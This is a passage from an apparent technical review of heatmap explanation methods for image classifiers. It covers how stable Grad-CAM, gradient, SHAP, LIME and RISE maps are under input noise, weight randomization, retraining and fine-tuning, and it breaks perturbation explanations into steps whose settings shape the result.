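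Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the maps were wrong. A gradient map measures how the network responds to tiny changes at one particular image, and it does so correctly both before and after the image is disturbed. The map changes because the network's slope is different at the disturbed image. On this view, an unstable pixel gradient is accurate, but few users want the information it gives, since most are asking what in the picture led to the answer.

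### Why Grad-CAM escapes part of the noise

Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer, so they pass through few of the layers that shatter gradients. The extreme case is a ResNet whose target layer feeds straight into global average pooling, where the channel weights are fixed by training and don't change with the image. In VGG-16, the gradients do depend on the image, but they don't pass through the thirteen convolutional layers that a pixel gradient has to cross.

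The feature maps that supply the locations consist of activations. In a ReLU network, activations change continuously as the image changes, but gradients can jump. In the zigzag example, moving the input by 0.01 changes the value by at most 0.07 but can change the slope by 10.

Averaging over positions removes more of the noise. In the checkerboard that Herdt and colleagues constructed, each block of four pixels has the values 1, 1, 1 and −1, so averaging gives 0.5 and removes the pattern. HiResCAM doesn't average the gradients, so it lacks this protection on networks such as VGG-16. Methods that use earlier layers for finer detail, such as LayerCAM, bring back some of the downsampling noise because their gradients pass through more of the network.

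Muzellec and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's maps changed less under random noise than the plain gradient's (0.31 against 0.67, where lower is steadier), and SmoothGrad's changed even less (0.22). Grad-CAM also had a higher faithfulness score (0.31) than SmoothGrad (0.23) or the plain gradient (0.18). They call Grad-CAM a "gray-box" method because it uses gradients from only the last layers, and they found that maps from such methods have an amount of fine detail between those of pixel gradients and perturbation methods.

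Grad-CAM is steady partly because its heatmaps are coarse. A 7-by-7 grid cannot show whether importance has moved from one pixel to its neighbor. The feature maps can also change with the image, because the lower layers process every pixel. If the weighted sum is weak everywhere, rescaling the largest value to 1 magnifies small differences, so the bright spot can move even when little has changed inside the network. In the many networks where the channel weights are constants, those constants come from training, so a second training run can produce different ones.

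## How heatmaps change when the model's weights change

A trained network's weights depend on its training images, their labels, and chance. Destroying what the network learned should therefore change its heatmaps. A second network trained on the same images from a different random start should produce similar heatmaps, provided both networks rely on the same evidence. Grad-CAM meets both expectations better than most methods, although part of its advantage depends on how researchers measure similarity.

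### Random weights

The best-known test of this kind is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced the top layer's weights in an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with random numbers. Then they did the same to the next block down, and continued for 17 steps until no trained weights remained. At each step, they compared the heatmaps with the originals. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

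Unlike gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps, the pictures from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same whichever layers had random weights. They look much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A viewer can easily take a clean outline of a bird as evidence that the network recognized the bird.

Adebayo and colleagues show how such outlines can arise in a tiny network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the neighboring positions where the ReLU is on. In an evenly colored area, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Along an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient changes there and the edge shows up, even if the filter is random.

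The shape of the bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape survives because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. For a white digit on a black background, for example, even random gradients produce a picture of the digit.

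Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on how similarity is measured. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods that failed. SSIM tends to give blocky maps high similarity scores, but that may not be the only reason. After the top layer is randomized, Grad-CAM still adds up the trained feature maps, but with different channel weights. If many feature maps are active on the bird, many different sets of weights will produce a bright area there.

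### Random labels

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The networks memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Because these networks learned no general relation between pictures and classes, their heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

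Gradient maps changed considerably, and Grad-CAM's bright areas broke into separate pieces. Guided backpropagation changed too, but it still assigned positive importance to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients changed mainly in the signs of its values, and the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. In their medical example, if a heatmap stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

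### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images used. A picture from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains nothing except the digit, so a random network responds to the strokes, and a trained network should too. Similar heatmaps would then be correct for both networks. The same could happen with ImageNet, where many photographs have a single object in the middle.

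They therefore designed tasks in which a network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name whichever object belonged to a list of five classes. It reached about 77 percent accuracy. With random weights, or with ImageNet weights and no fine-tuning, guided backpropagation highlighted both halves of the picture. After fine-tuning, it highlighted only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld judged this by eye on a handful of examples, but the change shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They conclude that the test may be too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

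Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test rewards noise. SSIM is a product of terms, one of which compares how two patches A and B vary:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the term is close to 0. A method that drew fresh random numbers for every map would therefore get almost the best possible score. Pixel gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may explain part of their success in the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises the possibility that random weights make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. It also notes that the outcome depends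 on how one draws the random weights.

A correct heatmap may also stay similar after weights are randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones because the skip connection carried most of the signal past that layer. Even without skip connections, strongly active regions tend to keep their influence. Suppose every activation in one group is ten times as large as every activation in a second group of the same size, and both groups feed into a unit with random weights. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time.

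Binder and colleagues then compared the methods on networks with their trained weights. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the probability more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, although both do better in the weight test. Binder and colleagues accept that destroying the weights should have some effect on a heatmap. They recommend using the test only to check for that effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

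Passing the weight-randomization test is little evidence that a heatmap is right. Grad-CAM passes, but when Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified a VGG-16 so that it could not use part of the image, Grad-CAM still highlighted animals in that part.

### Thirty networks from one recipe

Medical researchers were among the first to ask whether heatmaps stay consistent when a model is retrained. Arun and colleagues compared two InceptionV3 networks in 2020 and published a larger study in 2021. According to Elangovan and Ting's summary of the larger study in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), XRAI, a region-based method, gave the most repeatable maps on InceptionV3 but performed differently on DenseNet-121. Agreement between the two architectures was consistently low.

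Comparing two networks gives only a rough idea of how much maps vary. For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 networks of each architecture, changing only the random starting weights and the random order of the images. One dataset was Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The 30 ResNet-18 networks had similar accuracies, between 87.4 and 89.1 percent.

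For each image, they computed the mean of the 30 heatmaps at every pixel, μ, and the standard deviation at every pixel, σ. The signal-to-noise ratio compares their overall sizes:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The double bars denote overall size, as in Max-Sensitivity. Suppose two networks each produce a map with only two pixels. If the maps are (4, 2) and (2, 4), the mean is (3, 3), the standard deviation is (1, 1), and the ratio is 3. If the maps are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the mean and the standard deviation are both (2, 2), and the ratio is 1. A ratio of 1 can thus mean that two networks highlight entirely different places.

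The average ratios for Imagenette were as follows:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Pixel gradients | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
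| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, varied the most, and only Grad-CAM had signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) above 1. The share of a single network's map that comes from the average map, measured by squared values, is SNR²/(1 + SNR²). For ResNet-18, that share is about 85 percent for top-layer Grad-CAM, 58 percent for intermediate-layer Grad-CAM, 50 percent for LIME, 26 percent for pixel gradients and 13 percent for SHAP. LIME's share would probably be somewhat higher without the variation from its random sampling.

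For the SmoothGrad row, Woerl and colleagues applied the smoothing to Integrated Gradients. Averaging over noisy copies of an image made maps more stable when the image changed slightly, but not when the network was retrained. The averaging removes small fluctuations in one network's class score, whereas retraining produces a different score function.

Grad-CAM's lead may be partly an artifact. Its final ReLU removes negative values, while gradients and SHAP values can have either sign and so cancel out in the mean. Even unrelated maps, with each pixel drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29 everywhere, for a ratio of 1.73. Mostly dark maps would score lower, so no single correction works for all maps. Woerl and colleagues got a similar ranking when they compared the methods using SSIM on four images, but SSIM also favors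 smooth maps. The difference between the two Grad-CAM rows is easier to trust because it compares maps of the same kind.

Some of the disagreements are large enough to mislead a user. For a picture of a golf ball, the pixel gradients of one network barely overlapped with the average map. For a springer spaniel, even top-layer Grad-CAM maps differed enough to suggest different explanations. The researchers selected these examples for their large differences, so they don't show how much the maps usually differ.

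### Depth, width and the random start

To find out where the variation comes from, Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They trained 20 copies of each design, and the designs had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. They used pixel gradients as the heatmaps.

Maps were steadier in wider networks and less steady in deeper ones. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the width, as expected if the gradient averages over many paths. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling reduced steadiness the most, and networks without either had much steadier maps than the rest. Training a single linear layer is a convex problem, so every run heads toward the same minimum error. A network with ReLUs has many good solutions, and which one a run finds depends on chance.

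Depth affects Grad-CAM differently. On Imagenette, going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 lowered the ratio for pixel gradients from 0.59 to 0.44 but raised it for top-layer Grad-CAM from 2.36 to 3.17. This is consistent with Grad-CAM's gradients stopping at a late layer. On CIFAR-10, however, the ratio for top-layer Grad-CAM fell from 1.59 to 1.37, and with VGG19 it was only 0.82.

Giving every ResNet-18 the same starting weights raised the ratio for pixel gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the order of the images and other random choices during training must cause much of the variation. Replacing batch normalization with another kind made almost no difference. A slower, more conventional training procedure gave a ratio of 0.79, so the fast schedule was not the main cause either.

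Retraining can have stranger effects on the heatmaps of vision transformers, which Woerl and colleagues did not test. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) classifies transformers as "aligned," "inverted" or "unexplainable" according to how their heatmaps relate to the relevant part of the image. In one experiment, three training runs on identical data produced one model of each type. The makeup of the training data made some outcomes more likely but did not determine them.

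### Averaging over models

If the networks are independent, averaging their heatmaps cancels much of the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 networks raises it about 5.5-fold and averaging 50 raises it about 7-fold. For SHAP on ResNet-18, 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.39 to about 2.1. Woerl and colleagues note that 30 networks would bring every ratio in their results well above 1.

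Averaging requires training 30 networks instead of one and making 30 maps for every image. It also obscures the peculiarities of each network. That suits Woerl and colleagues, who want to use classifiers to learn about the world, for instance to find out which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumor will respond to treatment. But a hospital checking a network before installing it needs to see those peculiarities. If that network relies on a label in the corner of the scan and the other 29 do not, the average map will show the label at a thirtieth of its strength.

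The average of the 30 networks' gradient maps is the correct gradient map for their ensemble, a combined model that averages the networks' class scores. This is because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. A hospital that used the ensemble for its predictions could explain them with the averaged map.

An approach that needs less computation is to look at patterns across many images instead of at single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* scores regions of the image and computes how these scores correlate between models with different training. The correlations stayed stable when ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 networks started from different random weights, even though individual heatmaps can vary. This could help show whether a type of model tends to rely on a particular region, but not why a model gave a patient a particular diagnosis.

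### Retraining only the top, and changing the architecture

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, by Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), seems at first to contradict the findings on retraining. They trained models to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, using 1,367 images rated by 25 people. They made ten variants from each of six pretrained networks. For four of the networks, the Grad-CAM maps of the variants had an average correlation of 0.99. The average was 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161.

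Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the pretrained networks and trained only a small set of new layers on top, so all ten variants had identical feature maps for a given image. Only the channel weights that Grad-CAM applies to those maps could change. Woerl and colleagues retrained every layer, so the feature maps changed as well. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that much of the variation in Grad-CAM heatmaps after retraining comes from the feature maps. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and measures, and the ten variants also used different training and test splits.

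Highly correlated heatmaps can also disagree about which pixels are most important. For DenseNet161, the top 5 percent of pixels had an average intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.41, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the four networks with the most consistent heatmaps. Its predictions were just as consistent as theirs, so checking that retrained models give the same answers doesn't establish that their heatmaps agree.

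Agreement between different architectures was much weaker. Re Depaolini and Hasson first averaged the ten maps of each network, which should have removed some of the noise, but the Grad-CAM averages still had only low to moderate correlations with one another. The agreement varied widely from image to image. Networks also disagreed under methods that don't use gradients. LIME maps had correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 between variants of one network but low correlations between different networks. Maps made by hiding patches of the image one at a time had correlations near zero between most pairs of networks.

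Some of the variation in heatmaps reflects real differences between the models. People tend to rate sharp, well-made pictures as authentic, so a model can predict authenticity ratings fairly well by judging image quality. To check for this, the researchers removed the part of both the ratings and the predictions that quality could explain. After that, the predictions of the two VGG networks had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.01 and 0.03), while the other networks had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks also had the most unusual Grad-CAM maps, which is what we would expect if the maps reflect what each model uses.

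Combining all 60 variants raised the correlation between predictions and human ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single network. But making one heatmap for the combined model by hiding patches took several hours.

### Drift during fine-tuning

Weights also change when someone adapts a pretrained network to a new task. Elangovan and Ting followed three networks as they learned to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the training images) and then all layers for another ten. They compared the heatmaps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19 for 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the average IoU of the highlighted areas, where 1 means no change:

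| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the steadiest maps when they are made with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 does when they are made with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that calling a network's explanations stable makes no sense without naming the heatmap method. They want regulators to require makers of medical software to specify their method.

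The reversal is weaker than the averages make it look. Only InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 change places, and ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. The averages also weight rarer classes more heavily. Tuberculosis makes up 4 percent of the test images but 53 percent of the weight in the average, and it accounts for InceptionV3's entire lead under LayerCAM. Counting every image equally shrinks that lead from 0.078 to 0.019. InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 switch order between the two methods in only one of the five classes, pneumonia.

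The choice of measure affects the results at least as much as the choice of method. Elangovan and Ting also report the correlation between the early and late maps. ResNet50V2 is the steadiest of the three networks by correlation under both methods, but the least steady by IoU. Two maps that each cover most of the lungs can have a high IoU even if their brightest points are far apart.

The choice of heatmap method still makes a large difference in some cases. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's IoU was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. InceptionV3's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) also rose from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two epochs, while DenseNet201's barely changed, from 0.935 to 0.941. InceptionV3 may have learned to use different parts of the X-rays, in which case its heatmaps should have changed.

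### Faulty maps or different models?

It is easy to construct a case in which retraining really does change the evidence. Suppose that every boat in the training images is on water, and that the class score is

S = w₁ × hull + w₂ × water

where "hull" and "water" are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Any weights that add up to 1 give every training image of a boat a score of 1. One run might end with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, another with 0.2 and 0.8. The two models give the same answers on the training images, but one should have a bright hull in its heatmap and the other bright water. For a boat on a trailer, their scores are 0.9 and 0.2.

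The heatmap itself can also be at fault. Suppose a ResNet's last feature maps go straight into global average pooling, and all of them shift one cell to the left. A network can learn this shift by moving the weights within its filters. Each map's average stays the same, apart from what falls off the edge, so the class scores hardly change. But the Grad-CAM map moves by one cell, which is 32 pixels on a 7-by-7 grid. The heatmaps therefore mark different places, even though both networks use the same pixels and give nearly the same answers.

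Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, argue that the models are responsible for the variation in heatmaps. They retrained networks with different random seeds, then trained a simple classifier to tell which network a heatmap came from. Their consistency score is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. On chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 networks scored 0.33 with SHAP, which corresponds to the classifier naming the right network about 83 percent of the time, and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. On handwritten digits, single networks scored between 0 and 0.07 with SHAP, while support vector machines, an older type of model, scored 0.94.

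The support vector machines behave as expected from the boat example. Their training penalizes large weights, and among pairs of weights that add up to 1, the penalty is smallest for 0.5 and 0.5, so every run produces the same weights. Neural network training usually has no such unique solution.

The consistency score is very strict. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter in a single corner pixel, the classifier could tell the two networks' maps apart every time and the score would be 0, even if both networks highlighted the same lung. Watson and colleagues also found that common measures of a map's quality, including infidelity, correlated only weakly with consistency. They reason that if the maps are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the models. That is true, but the weak correlations don't establish that the maps are faithful. Their finding that the networks' middle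 layers differed greatly doesn't establish it either, because two networks can reach the same result from the same evidence by different internal steps.

Woerl and colleagues think both causes contribute. Looking through the maps of many networks, they had the impression that each network concentrated on somewhat different features of the class, with varying amounts of background noise. They also optimized images to raise a class score as far as possible. The images often showed more complete objects when 20 networks guided the optimization together than when one did, which suggests that each network had learned only some of the features. If so, SHAP's low ratio need not mean that it is a bad method, because a method that picks up more of what is particular to each model would also vary more between models.

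For Grad-CAM, the architecture helps narrow down why maps differ. In a ResNet with the right target layer, the map before the ReLU divides the class score exactly among the cells. If two retrained ResNets produce different maps, their cells contribute differently to the score, and any error comes from assuming that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. In VGG networks, averaging the gradients can also introduce errors.

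A user can check whether two models rely on different regions by hiding each highlighted region in turn and recording both models' scores. In the boat example, hiding the hull lowers the first model's score by 0.9 and the second's by 0.2, while hiding the water lowers them by 0.1 and 0.8. Each model's score falls most when the region highlighted in its own heatmap is hidden, so the heatmaps differ correctly. If both scores had fallen mainly when the hull was hidden, the heatmap that highlighted the water would be wrong.

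## The steps of a perturbation explanation and what can be set at each

A simple perturbation explanation is to hide the hull, then the water, and record how far the scores fall. This requires choosing which parts of the picture to test, whether to hide them one at a time, what to paint over them, and how to turn the scores into a ranking. Occlusion, LIME and RISE require the same four choices for every image, but their default settings determine most of them.

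Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, split the procedure into five steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the image | The image | A map of regions | The number of regions and their borders |
| 2. Choose what to hide | The list of regions | A list of combinations, one per sample | The number of samples and how to draw them |
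| 3. Fill in the hidden parts | The image, regions and combinations | Altered images | The fill-in value and the softness of the edges |
| 4. Run the model | The altered images | One number per image | Which class and which kind of output to record |
| 5. Score the regions | The combinations and the numbers | A heatmap | The formula and its settings |

A user can check the result of each step before starting the next. Regions appear as outlines over the picture, so if a border cuts through a tumor, the user can redraw it. The user can also throw out any altered images that look absurd. The model's outputs are measurements, so the user can check them for surprises but has no good reason to edit them. Trying another formula takes almost no time once the outputs exist, but changing the regions or the fill-in value means running the model again on every sample.

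*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how a method removes parts of the input, which model behavior it measures, and how it summarizes each part's influence. These correspond roughly to the fill-in value, the recorded output and the scoring formula. The framework has no separate choice for the regions, which it takes as given, and it treats sampling as a way to approximate formulas that would otherwise require testing every combination of parts. The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues mixed them to make more than 60 new methods. In this framework, occlusion, LIME and RISE all replace regions with a fixed value and measure the model's prediction, so they differ only in how they summarize the results.

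### Dividing the image

In occlusion, the region is usually a square that slides across the image. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared occlusion with RISE, they used a 64-pixel-wide square that moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions on a 224-by-224 image.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and hides or shows each patch as a unit. By default, it finds them with Quickshift, which looks for clusters of pixels close in both color and position. SLIC, another common method, spreads a chosen number of centers over the picture, assigns each pixel to the nearest center in color and position, and moves the centers until the regions settle. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared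 several of these methods on malaria images and found that they led to different explanations.

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides different regions in each sample instead of using fixed ones. It starts with a coarse 7-by-7 grid in which each cell is on or off, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. The cell borders fall in a different place each time, so each pixel gets its own score. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided hiding pixels independently because tiny scattered changes can change a model's output a lot, and because there would be far more possible masks.

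However the image is divided into regions, the explanation can only show how their presence or absence affects the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro." The sepia tone is everywhere in the picture, so scores for individual superpixels cannot explain the prediction. To test the tone's effect, a user would have to change the color of the whole picture.

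### Choosing combinations

Occlusion hides one region at a time, so it needs only one altered image per region but misses redundant evidence, such as a cat's two ears. LIME and RISE hide several regions at once. With 49 regions there are 2^49 combinations, or about 563 trillion, so both methods test a small random sample. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 samples for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and LIME with 1,000, the default in its code.

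The number of regions left visible in each sample also matters. RISE in effect flips a fair coin for each of its 49 cells, so between 18 and 31 cells stay visible about 95 percent of the time. LIME's original procedure first draws the number of visible regions at random and then draws which ones to show, so nearly complete and nearly empty pictures come up as often as half-hidden ones. Pictures with only two regions missing show how the model behaves close to the original image. Hiding half the regions gives more information about combinations, but the resulting picture may be unlike anything in the training data.

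A user can set the length of the list of combinations and can also inspect it, for example to check whether one of two neighboring regions ever appeared without the other. If not, no formula can separate their effects.

### Filling in the hidden parts

The original LIME paints hidden regions gray, and many later versions use black or the region's average color. RISE multiplies hidden pixels by zero after the usual preprocessing, which makes them the average color of the ImageNet photographs. Zero can therefore mean black in one program and gray in another, as with the baseline in Integrated Gradients.

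Blurring a region gives a more natural picture, but Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove the region, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. A blurred mountain, for instance, is still a large gray shape against the sky that a classifier could recognize.

Another option is to have a generative model paint something plausible into the gap, as a method called FIDO-CA does. Covert and colleagues favor a more thorough version of this idea, which averages the model's output over everything that could plausibly be there:

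F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x_S is the visible part of the image, and the average is over complete images X that match x_S. They show that only this way of removing features is consistent with the standard rules of probability, although it is hard to compute in practice.

Filling a hidden region with plausible content can conceal the model's dependence on that region, however. Suppose a classifier recognizes boats by the water, and a user masks the water below a boat. A generator trained on many images of boats will probably paint water back in, so the score will hardly change and the water will look unimportant. A gray fill would reveal the dependence, though part of the fall in the score might come from the strangeness of a boat on a gray rectangle. The generated fill tests whether the visible part already suggests the hidden part, while the gray fill tests what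 the model does when that part is gone.

### Running the model

The model turns each altered image into a number, usually the probability of one class. A user can instead record the class score, so that changes in competing classes don't affect the result, or the model's error, to find the regions that make its answer more correct. Choosing which class to map can be just as informative. To explain why a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, Petsiuk and colleagues made a map for "cow," which highlighted the only black sheep. They also applied RISE to a program that writes captions, recording the probability of a single word such as "horse" or "carriage."

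Reading some of the outputs before scoring the regions can reveal problems with the fill-in. If the model gives "boat" a probability of 0.45 when everything is hidden, the fill-in is either leaving evidence of a boat in the image or adding some of its own.

### Scoring the regions

Let u(S) be the recorded output when only the regions in the set S are visible, and let D be the set of all regions. Occlusion scores region i by how much the output falls when that region alone disappears:

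a_i = u(D) − u(D without i)

RISE scores a region by the average output over the samples in which it is visible. With N masks, the estimate for pixel λ is

a(λ) ≈ 1/(pN) × Σ_n u_n M_n(λ)

where u_n is the output for sample n, M_n(λ) is how visible the pixel is in that sample, from 0 to 1, and p is the average visibility, normally 0.5.

LIME fits a simple additive model to the outputs. It looks for a constant b_0 and one weight b_i per region that make the following sum as small as possible:

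Σ_n π_n × ( b_0 + Σ_{i in S_n} b_i − u(S_n) )² + penalty

The weights b_i are the region scores, and regions with negative scores count against the class. The factor π_n gives more influence to samples that resemble the original image. It equals exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the sample and the original, and the setting σ controls how quickly influence fades with distance. The penalty limits the number of regions in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten regions in their image example, chose them with Lasso, a regression technique, and then fitted the weights.

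If LIME's additive model predicts the image model's outputs badly, its weights are a poor summary of what the image model did. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user along with the explanation.

### An example with two regions

Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and a user tests all four combinations with gray and with blur:

| Visible regions | Output with gray | Output with blur |
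|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.45 |

With gray, showing A raises the output by 0.7 whether or not B is visible (0.8 − 0.1 and 0.9 − 0.2), and showing B always raises it by 0.1. An additive model with a constant of 0.1 and weights of 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B therefore fits perfectly. With blur, the constant is 0.45 and the weights are 0.4 and 0.05. The image and the image model are the same, but A's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.4 because blurring A leaves much of its evidence in the picture.

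A colored heatmap would hide most of this difference, because after rescaling so that A is 1, B is 0.14 with gray and 0.13 with blur. The fill-in value changed how much influence the regions seem to have, but hardly changed their proportions.

Changing the regions has a more visible effect. If the user treats A and B as one region, only the top and bottom rows of the table remain, and a gray fill gives the merged region a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The heatmap then shows B as brightly as A, although B contributed only an eighth of the total. No later step can correct this, because the model was never run with only A or only B hidden.

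The formulas agree less than they may seem to. The next table applies each one to the gray outputs and to a second case in which either region is enough, so that the output is 0.9 unless both are hidden, when it is 0.1. The LIME row assumes equal weight for all samples and no penalty:

| Formula | A and B, gray example | A and B, either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 |
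| LIME | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| RISE | 0.85 and 0.55 | 0.9 and 0.9 |

In the second case, occlusion gives both regions zero because hiding either one alone does not change the output. LIME gives each a weight of 0.4, but its additive model explains only two thirds of the variation in the outputs, which suggests that the regions interact. RISE scores include the general level of the output, so in the gray example a region with no influence would still get 0.5, the average over all four images. B's 0.55 therefore means that it matters only slightly. Subtracting from each score the average output when that region is hidden would restore 0.7 and 0.1.

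### Which steps matter most

In their own ImageNet tests, Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE did better than LIME and occlusion. On ResNet-50, its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.662 for occlusion. But the methods differed in their regions, samples, edges and formulas, so the comparison can't show which difference produced the advantage.

Pihlgren and Främling therefore split the methods into steps and recombined them. They tested over 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which required almost a billion runs of the models. To score a heatmap, they covered the image in stages with its average color, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The score is the average class probability in the first case minus that in the second, in percentage points, so higher is better.

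The table shows some of their results for different ways of choosing samples. PDA (prediction difference analysis) scores a region by how far the average output with that region hidden lies below the original output, and SHAP here means LIME's regression with sample weights chosen to approximate Shapley values:

| Regions hidden in each sample | Samples | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
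| One | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All but one | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random half | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random half | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Fewest or most first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random samples, the formulas score within two points of each other. Every formula loses at least five points when the random samples are replaced with a fixed order that starts with combinations hiding very few or very many regions. This order resembles the default in the SHAP software, but even the SHAP formula did better with random samples. The formulas tie in the top two rows because each region has only one informative sample, so they all rank the regions in the same order.

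The regions also affected the results. Replacing a 7-by-7 grid with about as many SLIC superpixels raised the average score from 15.8 to 18.0 for the RISE formula and from 15.0 to 17.4 for LIME. Smoothing the scores across region borders, so that a pixel near a border takes some of its score from the neighboring region, raised the RISE average with the grid from 15.8 to 17.8. Using SLIC and smoothing together gave 18.8.

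Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula has little effect, although most papers in the field present it as the main contribution. Their conclusion holds when there are many random samples, but with only 50, LIME and SHAP score 6.8 and the other two formulas score 16.0, a larger gap than any produced by the regions. This is probably because a regression with 49 weights and a constant has 50 unknowns, so it can match 50 outputs exactly, including any peculiarities of those images.

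The study varied the regions, samples, smoothing and formula but always used the same fill-in color, so it offers no evidence about the effect of that choice. Its score also depends on covering pixels with a flat color, which favors explanations made in a similar way.

### A network with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained network, even when researchers design the training images, because the network may ignore relevant objects. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made images with relevant objects both in the center and at the edge. The network they trained on these images reached 100 percent accuracy while ignoring the objects in the center.

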